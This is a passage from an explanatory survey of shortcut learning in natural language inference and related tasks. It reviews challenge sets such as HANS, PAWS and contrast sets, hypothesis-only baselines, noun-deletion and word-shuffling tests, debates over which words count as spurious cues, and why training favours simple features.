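Glockner and colleagues suspect that the models' errors on countries come from their word vectors, which are very similar for words used in similar contexts. Decomposable attention, which keeps its word vectors fixed, got 46.2% of contradictions right when the two words' vectors were moderately similar and 20.2% when they were nearly the same. Attention may make this worse by pairing words with similar vectors, but nobody in these studies tested that directly.

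In *Several Experiments on Investigating Pretraining and Knowledge-Enhanced Models for Natural Language Inference* (2019), BERT recognised 93% of the test's contradictions, while ESIM recognised 47%. BERT uses more attention than ESIM, so its success is evidence against the idea that attention itself causes the failure. That success more likely comes from pre-training on ordinary text, which gives a model far more evidence about which words exclude each other.

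A model that relates two words correctly can still fail when the rest of the sentence changes what that relation implies. "She is holding roses" entails "She is holding flowers", but "She is not holding roses" doesn't entail "She is not holding flowers". *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020) tested this with a dataset called MoNLI. After training on SNLI, BERT scored 94.4% on the sentences without negation and 2.2% on those with it. ESIM scored 86.6% and 39.4%. The labels are balanced, so guessing would get about half right, and a score of 2.2% means that BERT consistently applied the relation between the words and ignored the "not".

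### HANS (2019)

In the tests above, a model could go wrong by paying too much attention to shared words, but the researchers didn't specify exactly what rule it might be following. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, did. Their challenge set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), targets three rules, or heuristics, that a model trained on MNLI might use to decide that a premise entails a hypothesis:

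- Lexical overlap: the premise entails any hypothesis made from its words, in whatever order.
- Subsequence: the premise entails any unbroken run of its words.
- Constituent: the premise entails any complete unit of its grammatical structure, such as a clause.

These rules often work. "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", and the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. But "The actor was paid by the judge" contains the same words and doesn't entail the hypothesis.

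Every constituent is also a subsequence, and every subsequence is also a case of lexical overlap. McCoy and colleagues kept the three heuristics separate by making sure that no item written for one also fell under a narrower one.

HANS has ten templates for each heuristic, five where the heuristic gives the right answer and five where it doesn't. A template is a pair of sentence patterns with slots for nouns, verbs and other words. One template pairs "The lawyer by the actor ran" with the hypothesis "The actor ran", which doesn't follow. Each of the 30 templates produces 1,000 sentence pairs, and in half of the 30,000 pairs the first sentence entails the second. The entailed pairs include ones that drop an adjective ("Happy professors" becomes "Professors"), turn a passive sentence into an active one, or extract the clause after "because".

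McCoy and colleagues trained decomposable attention, ESIM, BERT and SPINN on MNLI. SPINN is a tree-based model that combines words into phrases by following a grammatical analysis supplied with the sentence. HANS has only two labels, so an answer of "neutral" or "contradiction" counts as "not entailed". The table gives accuracy in percent, and the last column is the average of the six HANS scores.

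| Model | MNLI test | Entailed: overlap | Entailed: subsequence | Entailed: constituent | Not entailed: overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent | HANS average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable attention | 72 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 50 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 50 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 2 | 6 | 11 | 51 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 16 | 4 | 16 | 55 |

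The average hides the failure because half the pairs are entailed:

HANS accuracy = ½ (accuracy on entailed pairs + accuracy on non-entailed pairs)

ESIM gave the same answer to almost all of the 30,000 pairs. Its average accuracy alone can't distinguish this from random guessing, because answering "entailment" every time gives ½ (100 + 0) = 50%, and tossing a coin gives ½ (50 + 50) = 50%.

The MNLI score hides the problem for a different reason. McCoy and colleagues found that only 261 of MNLI's 392,702 training pairs contradict the lexical overlap heuristic. At that rate, a test set of 10,000 pairs would have about seven such pairs, so a model could get them all wrong and lose less than a tenth of a percentage point. Linzen points out in *How well do neural NLP systems generalize?* that average scores mainly reflect the frequent sentence types, which are often very simple.

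More recent measurements of BERT are similar. *UNMASK* (2026) reports average accuracy over three training runs of 9.5%, 1.4% and 5.3% on non-entailed pairs for the three heuristics, and 52.4% on HANS as a whole. The overlap score varied a lot between runs, which a later section discusses.

#### Where each model fails

The scores for individual templates show that BERT was not following a single rule throughout. These are the 15 templates in which the premise does not entail the hypothesis, with accuracy in percent (DA is decomposable attention):

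| Premise | Hypothesis | DA | ESIM | SPINN | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Lexical overlap* | | | | | |
| The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | 0 | 0 | 1 | 25 |
| The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. | The banker called the tourists. | 4 | 4 | 6 | 18 |
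| The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. | The presidents saw the tourists. | 0 | 0 | 1 | 39 |
| The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Subsequence* | | | | | |
| The managers heard the secretary resigned. | The managers heard the secretary. | 4 | 2 | 9 | 2 |
| The managers near the scientist shouted. | The scientist shouted. | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
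| The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor. | The senator saw the actor. | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| The senators paid in the office danced. | The senators paid in the office. | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Before the actors presented the doctors arrived. | The actors presented the doctors. | 2 | 1 | 11 | 10 |
| *Constituent* | | | | | |
| Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor. | The senators ran. | 14 | 2 | 29 | 50 |
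| Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned. | The doctors resigned. | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker. | The lawyer saw the banker. | 0 | 0 | 1 | 22 |
| The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author. | The athletes saw the author. | 1 | 3 | 20 | 1 |
| Probably the artists saw the authors. | The artists saw the authors. | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

BERT got half the pairs right when the hypothesis was the clause after a word like "unless" or "if", but none when it was the premise's other clause. It also got none right when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object.

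Decomposable attention ignores word order, so it cannot detect such a swap. BERT does not have that limitation. McCoy and colleagues cite separate work in which the same pre-trained model did well at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling a subject from an object. They conclude that BERT probably had the grammatical information, but that training on MNLI did too little to make the model use it. In support, they report that ESIM, SPINN and BERT did very well on HANS after training on similar examples, a result discussed in the section on richer datasets.

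SPINN is the most useful comparison for judging attention because it doesn't use any. It did better than the two older attention models on the subsequence and constituent items, so its grammatical analysis seems to have helped a little. But removing attention wasn't enough to avoid the heuristics. SPINN still got about 94% of the non-entailed pairs wrong, and BERT, which relies on attention throughout, did better overall.

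#### Are the sentences fair?

A model might fail on HANS because the sentences are strange. Few people would write "The lawyer by the actor ran". To reduce this risk, McCoy and colleagues chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly, avoiding sentences in which, for example, a book reads a student. Where an item depended on the constructions a verb allows, they used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in each of those constructions in MNLI's training set.

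The entailed pairs better answer the objection that odd phrasing caused the errors, because they are phrased just as oddly. BERT got 100% right on pairs in which a sentence like "The tourists by the actor called the authors" entails "The tourists called the authors". If odd phrasing alone explained its errors, BERT should have made errors on these pairs too. However, each HANS template has 1,000 pairs no matter how rare the construction is in real text, so BERT's 12% average accuracy on non-entailed pairs is not an estimate of how often it would fail in practice.

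Some of the sentences are hard for people too. Crowd workers averaged 76% on HANS, even after McCoy and colleagues excluded 105 of the 200 participants for missing at least one easy control question. In an earlier study, crowd workers averaged 92% on MNLI. Three trained linguists averaged 97% on HANS, so the labels are mostly sound, but careful reading matters. Some items resemble sentences that psychologists use to mislead readers. After reading "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", some people say that Jerry played the violin.

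The crowd workers got 75% of the entailed pairs and 77% of the non-entailed pairs right, whereas BERT got about 97% and 12%. Difficulty alone would have lowered both of BERT's scores, as it did the crowd workers'.

### PAWS (2019)

Word order matters in paraphrase detection as well. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) gives the example of "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York", which have the same words but different meanings. Models trained on QQP tend to classify such pairs as paraphrases. QQP has only about 1,000 pairs with identical words, and 80% of those are paraphrases.

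PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling) supplies the missing sentence pairs, which share the same words but can differ in meaning. A program labels each word in a sentence by part of speech and marks the names of people, places and organisations. It then rearranges the words, putting each into a slot of the right type, and uses a language model to find a natural-sounding result. For example, "Can a bad person become good?" becomes "Can a good person become bad?" The program discarded about 97% of the source sentences because it could not find a good enough rearrangement.

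People then corrected or rejected the new sentences, and five others judged whether each pair had the same meaning. Zhang and colleagues kept only the pairs on which at least four of the five agreed. Among the remaining pairs made from QQP questions, individual judgements matched the majority 95.8% of the time. This isn't quite a human test score, because the selection had removed the pairs that people disagreed on most, but the figure was 92.0% even before this selection.

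Zhang and colleagues tested six models on these pairs, first after training on QQP alone and then after training on QQP plus about 12,000 PAWS pairs. The last column shows a different measure, the area under the precision–recall curve (AUC), which is higher when a model ranks true paraphrases above other pairs.

| Model | QQP accuracy | PAWS accuracy, trained on QQP | PAWS accuracy, trained on both | PAWS AUC, trained on both |
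|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 83.2 | 29.0 | 30.0 | 27.3 |
| BiLSTM | 86.3 | 34.8 | 57.6 | 52.3 |
| ESIM (simplified) | 85.3 | 38.9 | 66.5 | 48.1 |
| Decomposable attention | 87.8 | 33.3 | 67.4 | 51.1 |
| DIIN | 89.2 | 32.8 | 83.8 | 77.8 |
| BERT | 90.5 | 33.5 | 85.0 | 83.1 |

About 31% of these PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so a program that always answered "paraphrase" would score about 31%. After training on QQP, all six models score close to that. The bag-of-words model, which has no attention, and BERT, which consists largely of attention, are only 4.5 points apart on PAWS, and the other four do about as badly.

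Always answering "not a paraphrase" would score about 69%, so decomposable attention's rise from 33.3% to 67.4% may mean only that it learned to answer "no" more often, not that it learned anything about word order. Its AUC of 51.1, far below BERT's 83.1, supports this explanation. On a second version of PAWS, made from Wikipedia sentences, it scored 57.1%, only slightly above the 55.8% that always answering "no" would get.

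Zhang and colleagues then ran decomposable attention on word vectors from a BiLSTM, which reads the whole sentence in order. The model's score on the Wikipedia version rose to 68.6%. BERT reached 90.4%, and DIIN, a much smaller network that compares the words of the two sentences in detail, reached 88.6%. Attention between sentences therefore helps little with this task unless the vectors it compares contain information about word order. The ESIM result provides little evidence about attention either way, because the version Zhang and colleagues describe doesn't compare individual words across the two sentences.

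### Contrast sets (2020)

The sets so far all began with a suspicion about how models fail. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposes a test that depends less on guessing the right cue. Experts on a dataset, ideally its creators, slightly edit examples from its test set so that the correct answer changes. They don't consult a model while editing, so they can't tailor the edits to one model's mistakes.

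For example, one dataset tests whether models understand the order of events. In "Colonel Collins followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut", she was picked first. Changing "once" to "before" reverses the order and changes almost nothing else. If a model got the original right by relying on some other feature of the sentence, that feature is still there and now points to the wrong answer.

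Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets, usually spending one to three minutes on each edit. The table shows six that involve reading text. The scores are accuracy for the first three, F1 for DROP and Quoref, and the percentage of exactly correct answers for ROPES. Consistency is the percentage of cases in which the model gets the original and all its edited versions right.

| Dataset | Task | Model | Original test | Contrast set | Consistency |
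|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Is a film review positive? | BERT | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Does an argument support a claim? | RoBERTa | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions on a passage | RoBERTa | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| DROP | Counting and arithmetic on a passage | MTMSN | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref | Working out who or what a passage refers to | XLNet | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
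| ROPES | Applying a passage to a new situation | RoBERTa | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |

These losses are large, but the scores are still far above the near-zero scores on HANS. A model whose predictions did not change with the edits to film reviews would misclassify almost every edited review whose original it had classified correctly. BERT classified 84.2% of the edited reviews correctly, so its predictions must usually have changed. The edits often replaced several phrases in a review, which may have made the change easier to detect.

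Consistency guards against the problem with averages on HANS. A model that gives the same answer to an example and its opposite always gets one of the two right, so its average score is 50% but its consistency is zero. But consistency isn't comparable across datasets, because IMDb has one edited version per original and BoolQ has nearly five, which gives a model more chances to make a mistake on BoolQ.

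Another contrast set covers an older task, grammatical analysis, and shows that a high average score can hide a specific weakness. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the last phrase describes the talks, but in "They demanded talks with great urgency", it describes the demanding. The parser that Gardner and colleagues tested attaches 95.7% of words correctly on a standard collection of news text. Its consistency on edits like this one was only 17.3%, which means it rarely changed its analysis when the phrase changed.

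To check whether the edited examples were simply harder, the researchers answered questions that their teammates had edited. Their scores fell by 0.4 points on IMDb (against 9.6 for the models), 1.2 on PERSPECTRUM (4.6), 3.0 on ROPES (15.2) and 6.8 on Quoref (15.1). Extra difficulty could therefore explain a fair part of the models' loss on Quoref, but almost none of it on IMDb. The researchers specialize in language processing, so they probably read more carefully than most people would.

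Gardner and colleagues stress that a contrast set can show that a model has not learned a task but can't show that it has. Nobody can write every possible edit, and a model might pass every one in the set while depending on a feature the experts never thought to change.

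## What in the training data lets a model score well without the intended reasoning?

A challenge set keeps the task intact but uses examples where a cue no longer predicts the answer. Researchers have also removed something the task needs, such as the premise, the question or all the nouns, and measured how much accuracy remains. On several well-known datasets, models keep much of their accuracy.

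### Labels from the hypothesis alone

An NLI label describes how two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, relate, so someone who sees only the hypothesis should do little better than guess. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained fastText, a simple classifier that uses single words and pairs of neighbouring words, on hypotheses without their premises. It classified 67.0% of SNLI's test pairs correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label (the majority baseline).

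In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018), Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues ran this test on ten datasets with a recurrent network. The table shows percent accuracy on the development set for MultiNLI and on the test set for the others.

| Dataset | Source of the hypotheses | Majority baseline | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers wrote one per label | 34.3 | 69.0 |
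| MultiNLI (matched) | Workers wrote one per label | 35.5 | 55.5 |
| SPR | Templates such as "X was sentient" | 65.4 | 86.6 |
| SciTail | Science questions and their answers | 60.0 | 66.6 |
| JOCI | Computer-generated sentences | 57.3 | 62.6 |
| FN+ | Premise with a word replaced | 57.5 | 61.1 |
| SICK | Rules applied to captions | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| MPE | Simplified captions | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| ADD-1 | Premise with an adjective added or removed | 85.3 | 85.3 |
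| DPR | Premise with a pronoun replaced | 50.0 | 50.0 |

SNLI, whose workers knew the label before writing the sentence, has by far the largest gain. In MultiNLI, the workers' habits carried over from genre to genre. Gururangan and colleagues' fastText model scored 53.9% on the genres it was trained on and 52.3% on new ones.

A hypothesis-only model can score well even when the hypotheses aren't sloppily written. In SPR, anyone who knows what the words mean can tell without a premise that "Experts were sentient" is true and "The campaign was sentient" is false. In FN+, however, replacing a word often produced nonsense such as "That is the way the system creations", and such nonsense was usually labelled "not entailed". Poliak and colleagues read samples of the classifier's correct answers and found that 88% of the hypotheses labelled "entailed" were grammatical, compared with 20% of those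 labelled "not entailed".

A dataset can contain shortcuts even if the classifier scores low on it. On SICK, the classifier gave the most common label every time, yet Gururangan and colleagues cite earlier work in which negation was highly predictive of SICK's labels. BERT's earlier score of 56.9% on SICK after training on SNLI also looks worse now, because always giving SICK's most common label would get the same score.

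### The words that give the label away

Poliak and colleagues measured how strongly a word w points to a label l by counting:

p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w)

In the SNLI counts, "Nobody" occurred in 52 hypotheses, all of them contradictions. "Sleeping" occurred 108 times, 88% of them in contradictions, and "tall" 44 times, 93% of them in neutral hypotheses. In MPE, where the classifier had gained nothing, even the words most predictive of a label were spread much more evenly across the labels. For example, 51% of the occurrences of "sitting" were in contradictions.

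Gururangan and colleagues used a related measure, pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(w, l) = log [ p(w, l) / (p(w) p(l)) ]

It is zero when the word and the label are unrelated and positive when they occur together more often than chance would predict. They added 100 to each count so that very rare words wouldn't top the list. These are some of the words they found, with the habits they think produced them:

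| Label | Typical words | Likely habit |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | animal, instrument, outdoors, some, at least | Replace a specific word or number with a vaguer one |
| Neutral | tall, sad, popular, favorite, because | Add a plausible detail or reason |
| Contradiction | nobody, no, never, nothing, sleeping, cat | Deny the premise, or swap the activity or the animal |

Sleeping contradicts almost any activity in a photo, and a hypothesis about a cat contradicts a photo of a dog, which many of the photos showed. Some of the workers' habits may come from the instructions. SNLI's workers were shown the example used at the start to illustrate NLI, two dogs running through a field. Its entailed hypothesis mentions "animals outdoors", and its neutral hypothesis adds a purpose, "to catch a stick".

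Hypothesis length is also a cue. In SNLI, the median neutral hypothesis has nine tokens, while 60% of entailed hypotheses have seven or fewer, perhaps because workers wrote many of them by deleting words from the premise. Every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise in 8.8% of entailed pairs, compared with 0.2% of other pairs. Since SNLI's labels are balanced, about 96% of the pairs with this complete overlap are entailed, so a model can improve its SNLI score by using the lexical overlap heuristic that HANS was built to detect. MultiNLI has a similar pattern.

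Even the most predictive words are fairly rare, so no single word explains fastText's 67% score, which has to come from many different cues.

### Do models that see the premise use these cues?

A hypothesis-only classifier proves that a dataset contains usable cues. A model that also sees the premise might still ignore them. To investigate, Gururangan and colleagues called every test pair that fastText got right "easy" and every other pair "hard". They then scored three ordinary NLI models on both groups (accuracy in percent):

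| Model | SNLI: all | SNLI: easy | SNLI: hard | MultiNLI matched: all | MultiNLI matched: easy | MultiNLI matched: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable attention | 84.7 | 92.4 | 69.4 | 72.0 | 85.3 | 55.8 |
| ESIM | 85.8 | 92.6 | 71.3 | 74.1 | 86.2 | 59.3 |
| DIIN | 86.5 | 93.4 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 87.6 | 64.1 |

Gururangan and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on cues in the hypothesis. The gaps of 21 to 30 points between easy and hard pairs fit that conclusion but don't prove it, because hard pairs may also be harder for other reasons, and the paper has no human scores for the two groups to rule this out. The models also partly used the premise, since they got most of the hard pairs right, while fastText got all of them wrong. On MultiNLI, DIIN beat decomposable attention by 8.3 points on hard pairs and only 2.3 on easy ones, so its higher overall score came mainly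 from pairs whose hypothesis was misleading or uninformative.

### Questions without passages and passages without questions

In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) ran similar tests on reading comprehension. They made the question useless by pairing each passage and its answer with a random question. They made the passage useless by replacing it with gibberish that had the candidate answers scattered through it.

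In the Children's Book Test (CBT), a model reads 20 sentences of a story and fills in a missing word in the next one. The question in Who-did-What is a news sentence with a person's name missing, and the passage is another article about the same events. CNN's questions are highlights of news articles with a name missing, and its makers replaced all names with arbitrary codes. The scores are accuracy, or F1 for SQuAD:

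| Dataset | Model | Both | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBT, missing verbs | Key-value memory network | 52.5 | 55.7 | 36.0 |
| CBT, missing names | Gated-attention reader | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
| Who-did-What | Gated-attention reader | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| CNN | Gated-attention reader | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| SQuAD | QANet | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

For missing verbs, the model did better without the story than with it. The rest of a sentence often suggests the verb, so the questions aren't necessarily badly written, but the score is a poor measure of whether the model can read the story. On one task in bAbI, a set of 20 tasks generated from templates, a model got 60% right without the question and 39% with it.

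Kaushik and Lipton call SQuAD unusually carefully designed. But its question-only score is low partly because each answer has to be a span of the passage, and a model can't find that span when the passage is replaced with gibberish. Tests that remove the question or the passage also can't detect word matching, which requires both and appears to be the weakness behind Jia and Liang's results.

### Deleting all the nouns

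In *NLI Data Sanity Check*, Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021) deleted every word of a given grammatical class from both sentences of each pair. The smaller BERT, trained on ordinary MultiNLI, got 83.7% of the unaltered pairs right and 69.8% of the same pairs with the nouns deleted.

After the deletion, one neutral pair that BERT still got right read "The had been found in a in the" and "The that was in the was powdered". It's hard to see what a correct answer would be based on. But another pair, "To be sure, not all are" and "Every single is a", still looks like a contradiction, so some of the remaining accuracy comes from meaning that survived the deletion.

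A follow-up, Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2022), in *How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?*, covered eight GLUE tasks with the smaller RoBERTa. These are six of them:

| Task | Nothing removed | No nouns in the test data | No nouns in the training data | No nouns in either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 87.9 | 72.9 | 85.6 | 77.5 |
| QQP (paraphrase) | 91.3 | 72.6 | 86.7 | 84.2 |
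| MRPC (paraphrase) | 88.7 | 82.4 | 86.3 | 80.2 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 94.6 | 87.3 | 94.0 | 88.8 |
| RTE (a small NLI dataset) | 70.0 | 53.8 | 47.3 | 47.3 |
| CoLA (grammaticality) | 64.1 | 17.8 | 39.7 | 34.3 |

All scores are accuracy except CoLA's, which is a correlation multiplied by 100, so that zero means no relation to the right answers.

The model fine-tuned on MultiNLI without nouns scored 85.6% when the test pairs contained nouns, but only 77.5% when they didn't. It was therefore using nouns that it had never seen in its MultiNLI training, presumably because it had already learned their meanings in pre-training. The result shows only that fine-tuning can do without nouns.

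Deleting the nouns from a grammatical sentence usually makes it ungrammatical, but its official label is still "grammatical", so a model that correctly rejects the altered sentence loses points. CoLA's drop from 64.1 to 17.8 therefore doesn't show that its model understands more.

Talman and colleagues also looked for cues that RoBERTa could have used. In MRPC, 76% of the noun-free pairs it got right still contained a word in one sentence and a paraphrase of it in the other. In SST-2, a dictionary of emotional words pointed to the right answer for 383 of the 761 sentences it got right. Such words are legitimate evidence of sentiment, since a review that has lost its nouns but kept "awful" is still negative. RoBERTa could also sometimes guess the missing nouns. In MRPC, it guessed a missing noun correctly 34.1% of the time when the rest of the sentence was intact, and 14.7% of the time when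 all the other nouns were missing too.

The drop in score depends on which kind of words are deleted, not only on how many. In the experiment with BERT on MultiNLI, removing about 82,000 nouns from the test data lowered the score by 13.9 points, and removing fewer than 18,000 adverbs lowered it by 11.3. The drop for adverbs may be so large partly because taggers usually count "not" and "never" as adverbs. These words are among the strongest cues for contradiction, but they also change what a sentence means, so a model that reasoned properly would also score lower without them.

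Talman and colleagues found that removing nouns lowered the larger RoBERTa's accuracy from 73.8% to 43.7% on the first part of ANLI, a dataset whose workers wrote hypotheses to fool a model. Guessing would get 33.3%, so RoBERTa kept about a quarter of its advantage over guessing, whereas BERT kept about 72% of its advantage on MultiNLI. The two deletions aren't quite equal, because ANLI's texts are longer and lost more words per pair. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) reports a similar contrast between the two datasets for large language models, which a later section discusses.

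### Shuffling the words

The task should also require attention to word order. *UnNatural Language Inference* (Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2021) shuffled the words within each premise and each hypothesis so that none stayed in its original position. One premise became "restaurants and use feet of fashionable lie the in Boats within bars daily". The larger RoBERTa still correctly judged that it entails a similarly shuffled sentence about boats being close to bars and restaurants.

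Sinha and colleagues shuffled the words in each pair 100 times. For 98.7% of MultiNLI pairs, RoBERTa gave the official label to at least one of the 100 versions. A model that guessed at random among three labels would score about 100% on this measure, because its probability of missing all 100 times is (2/3)¹⁰⁰, which is practically zero. The figure is therefore not an accuracy. Sinha and colleagues also report better evidence, which is that the models' outputs on shuffled text differed significantly from guessing.

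According to Talman and colleagues, *Out of Order* (2020) found that BERT-based models kept fairly high scores on GLUE tasks after their input words were shuffled, mainly because the individual words still carried the information the models needed. *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad* (2021) concludes that destructive changes to the input leave models' predictions largely unaffected. Sinha and colleagues found the same insensitivity in recurrent and convolutional networks, so it isn't unique to Transformers.

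Even pre-training may depend less on word order than expected. *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021) pre-trained models on shuffled sentences and attributed most of the benefit of pre-training to statistics on which words occur together, not to grammar.

But a model that is insensitive to word order on one dataset may still use it on another. When Talman and colleagues shuffled the words in the first part of ANLI, RoBERTa's accuracy dropped from 73.8% to 35.5%, close to guessing. When they shuffled blocks of three words but kept the order within each block, it scored 49.4%. On MultiNLI, a model can often do without word order because the words alone suggest the answer.

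### Should any single word predict the label?

"Nobody" in an SNLI hypothesis is plainly a cue. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a much broader definition. They argue that no single word should tell a reader anything about the label in a language-understanding task, because context can always change what the word contributes. "Amazing" usually means praise, but it can follow "not" or be sarcastic. They call a task a competency problem if, for every single feature xᵢ (here, the presence of a word),

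p(y | xᵢ) = 1 / (number of labels)

On this view, any word that predicts the label is a cue, even if it seems relevant.

Gardner and colleagues model human habits as selective rejection. Imagine a collector who draws from a perfectly balanced supply of positive and negative reviews, but discards a negative review containing "amazing" with probability r and draws again. For every positive review with that word, 1 − r negative ones remain, so the positive share is

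1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

If r is 0.5, two thirds of the reviews with "amazing" are positive. The formula doesn't include the size of the dataset, so collecting more reviews in the same way makes the imbalance easier to detect but doesn't bring the share back to half.

To detect it, they use a z-test, which compares the observed share p̂ with the expected share p₀ among n occurrences. Take an invented word that appears in 900 SNLI hypotheses, 45% of them contradictions. With three balanced labels, the expected share is one third:

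z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n) = (0.450 − 0.333) / √(0.333 × 0.667 / 900) ≈ 7.4

The share is 7.4 standard errors above what chance predicts (z = 7.4). Gardner and colleagues test 28,000 words at once, so they use a strict threshold, equivalent to a z of about 5. If the word had appeared in only 100 hypotheses, the same 45% would give a z of about 2.5, below the threshold. PMI without smoothing would rank the two cases equally.

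The test picks out many words that look harmless. "For" and "to" have the highest z-values for the neutral label, and "there" has the highest for entailment. However, a very common word can be picked out because of a tiny imbalance. If a word occurred 90,000 times, it would be enough for 34.2% of those occurrences to have the same label. A high z-value means the correlation is unlikely to be an accident, but the word may still be little help in guessing the label.

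### When a predictive word also matters

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this definition treats very different words alike. Suppose reviewers in some dataset like pizza, and one writes "the pizza was amazing". Both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive label. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the review positive, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" probably doesn't.

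A word is informative if it predicts the label, and the label is invariant to a word if changing the word doesn't change the label. "Pizza" is informative even though the label is invariant to it. Eisenstein thinks efforts to clean up datasets should focus on words with both properties.

He argues this with a toy grammar for restaurant reviews. In a simplified version, a share (1 + α)/2 of pizza reviews are positive, which is 70% if α is 0.4. Among diners who prefer sushi, α might be −0.4, and only 30% of pizza reviews would be positive. A model that had learned to treat "pizza" as a sign of a positive review would then misclassify many of them, although no word had changed its meaning.

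"Delicious" behaves differently. Suppose half the reviews are positive, and writers use a negation in 10% of both the positive and the negative ones, as in "wasn't disappointing" or "wasn't delicious". Then 90% of reviews with a favourable adjective are positive, so the adjective fails the competency test even though nobody was careless or biased. In this example, it would pass only if writers used negation exactly half the time. Then neither the adjective nor the negation would predict the label alone, although changing either would still reverse the verdict. In real language, almost every word will be at least slightly informative about the label.

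Part of this disagreement is about what a dataset is for. Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" is useful to someone who only wants to sort reviews. They object to treating the result as evidence of understanding, since a model can get it without learning what negation does. Eisenstein's distinction is more useful to someone worried about new data, because how often people praise pizza is more likely to change than what "amazing" means. But applying it requires someone who knows the task to decide which words should matter, since word counts can't show this.

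Negation was one of the first cues that researchers identified in NLI, yet adding "not" to a hypothesis can change the correct label. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that features like this, which do affect the label, are common in language tasks, so training a model to ignore them all would be a mistake. Deleting examples can also create new cues. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction containing "no" would make the word a cue for the other two labels.

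Even a word that everyone would call a cue does harm only if the model relies on it. Gardner and colleagues tested this by giving trained models single-word inputs. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z-values with the 50 that had the lowest. When ALBERT, an encoder related to BERT, was trained on SNLI, the probability it gave the associated label was higher for the high-z words by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. For RoBERTa trained on RTE, the difference for entailment was only 2.2 points, which they attribute to RTE having roughly a hundredth as much training data. Single-word inputs are nothing like real sentences, as they acknowledge, so the words may have a different effect in context.

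## Why does training settle on cues?

The existence of cues doesn't by itself explain why models rely on them, because the intended rule would also get nearly all the training examples right, usually more than any cue does. A worked example with invented numbers shows how weakly training can favor that rule.

Take a training set with two equally common labels and a cue that agrees with the label in 98% of examples. The usual loss function, cross-entropy, is −ln p for each example, where p is the probability the model gave to the right label. A model that guesses gives each label a probability of 0.5, so its loss is 0.69. A model that uses only the cue does best if it is calibrated, which here means 98% confident in the label the cue indicates. Its average loss is

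−0.98 ln 0.98 − 0.02 ln 0.02 ≈ 0.020 + 0.078 = 0.098

The cue alone therefore removes about 86% of the loss. Learning the intended rule would remove the remaining 14% or so, but four fifths of that comes from the one example in 50 that contradicts the cue.

The training signal shrinks even more than the loss. Training adjusts each parameter according to the gradient, which is how fast the loss changes as that parameter changes. For a feature that always matches the label, each example contributes to the gradient in proportion to 1 − p. While the model is guessing, the average contribution is 0.5. Once it uses the cue, the average is

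0.98 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 0.98 ≈ 0.039

or about a thirteenth as much. On a random test split, switching from the cue to the rule would raise accuracy by only two points. A large network can also remove the remaining loss by memorising the exceptions, which wouldn't help it with new ones.

### Simplicity bias and gradient starvation

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to learn only the simplest features that solve a task, even when more complex ones would make them more robust. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) prove a version of it for networks with one hidden layer and no attention. If a linear boundary separates the labels, such a network depends mainly on the feature that defines that boundary, no matter how many complex features are also available.

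*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) shows how heavily networks can rely on simple features. In one artificial dataset, one simple feature and 249 complex ones all predicted the label. After training, a network separated the labels perfectly when the researchers scrambled all the complex features, but did no better than chance when they scrambled the simple one. In another dataset, each image combined a handwritten digit with a small photograph. The networks used only the digit, although one of them could reach 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone.

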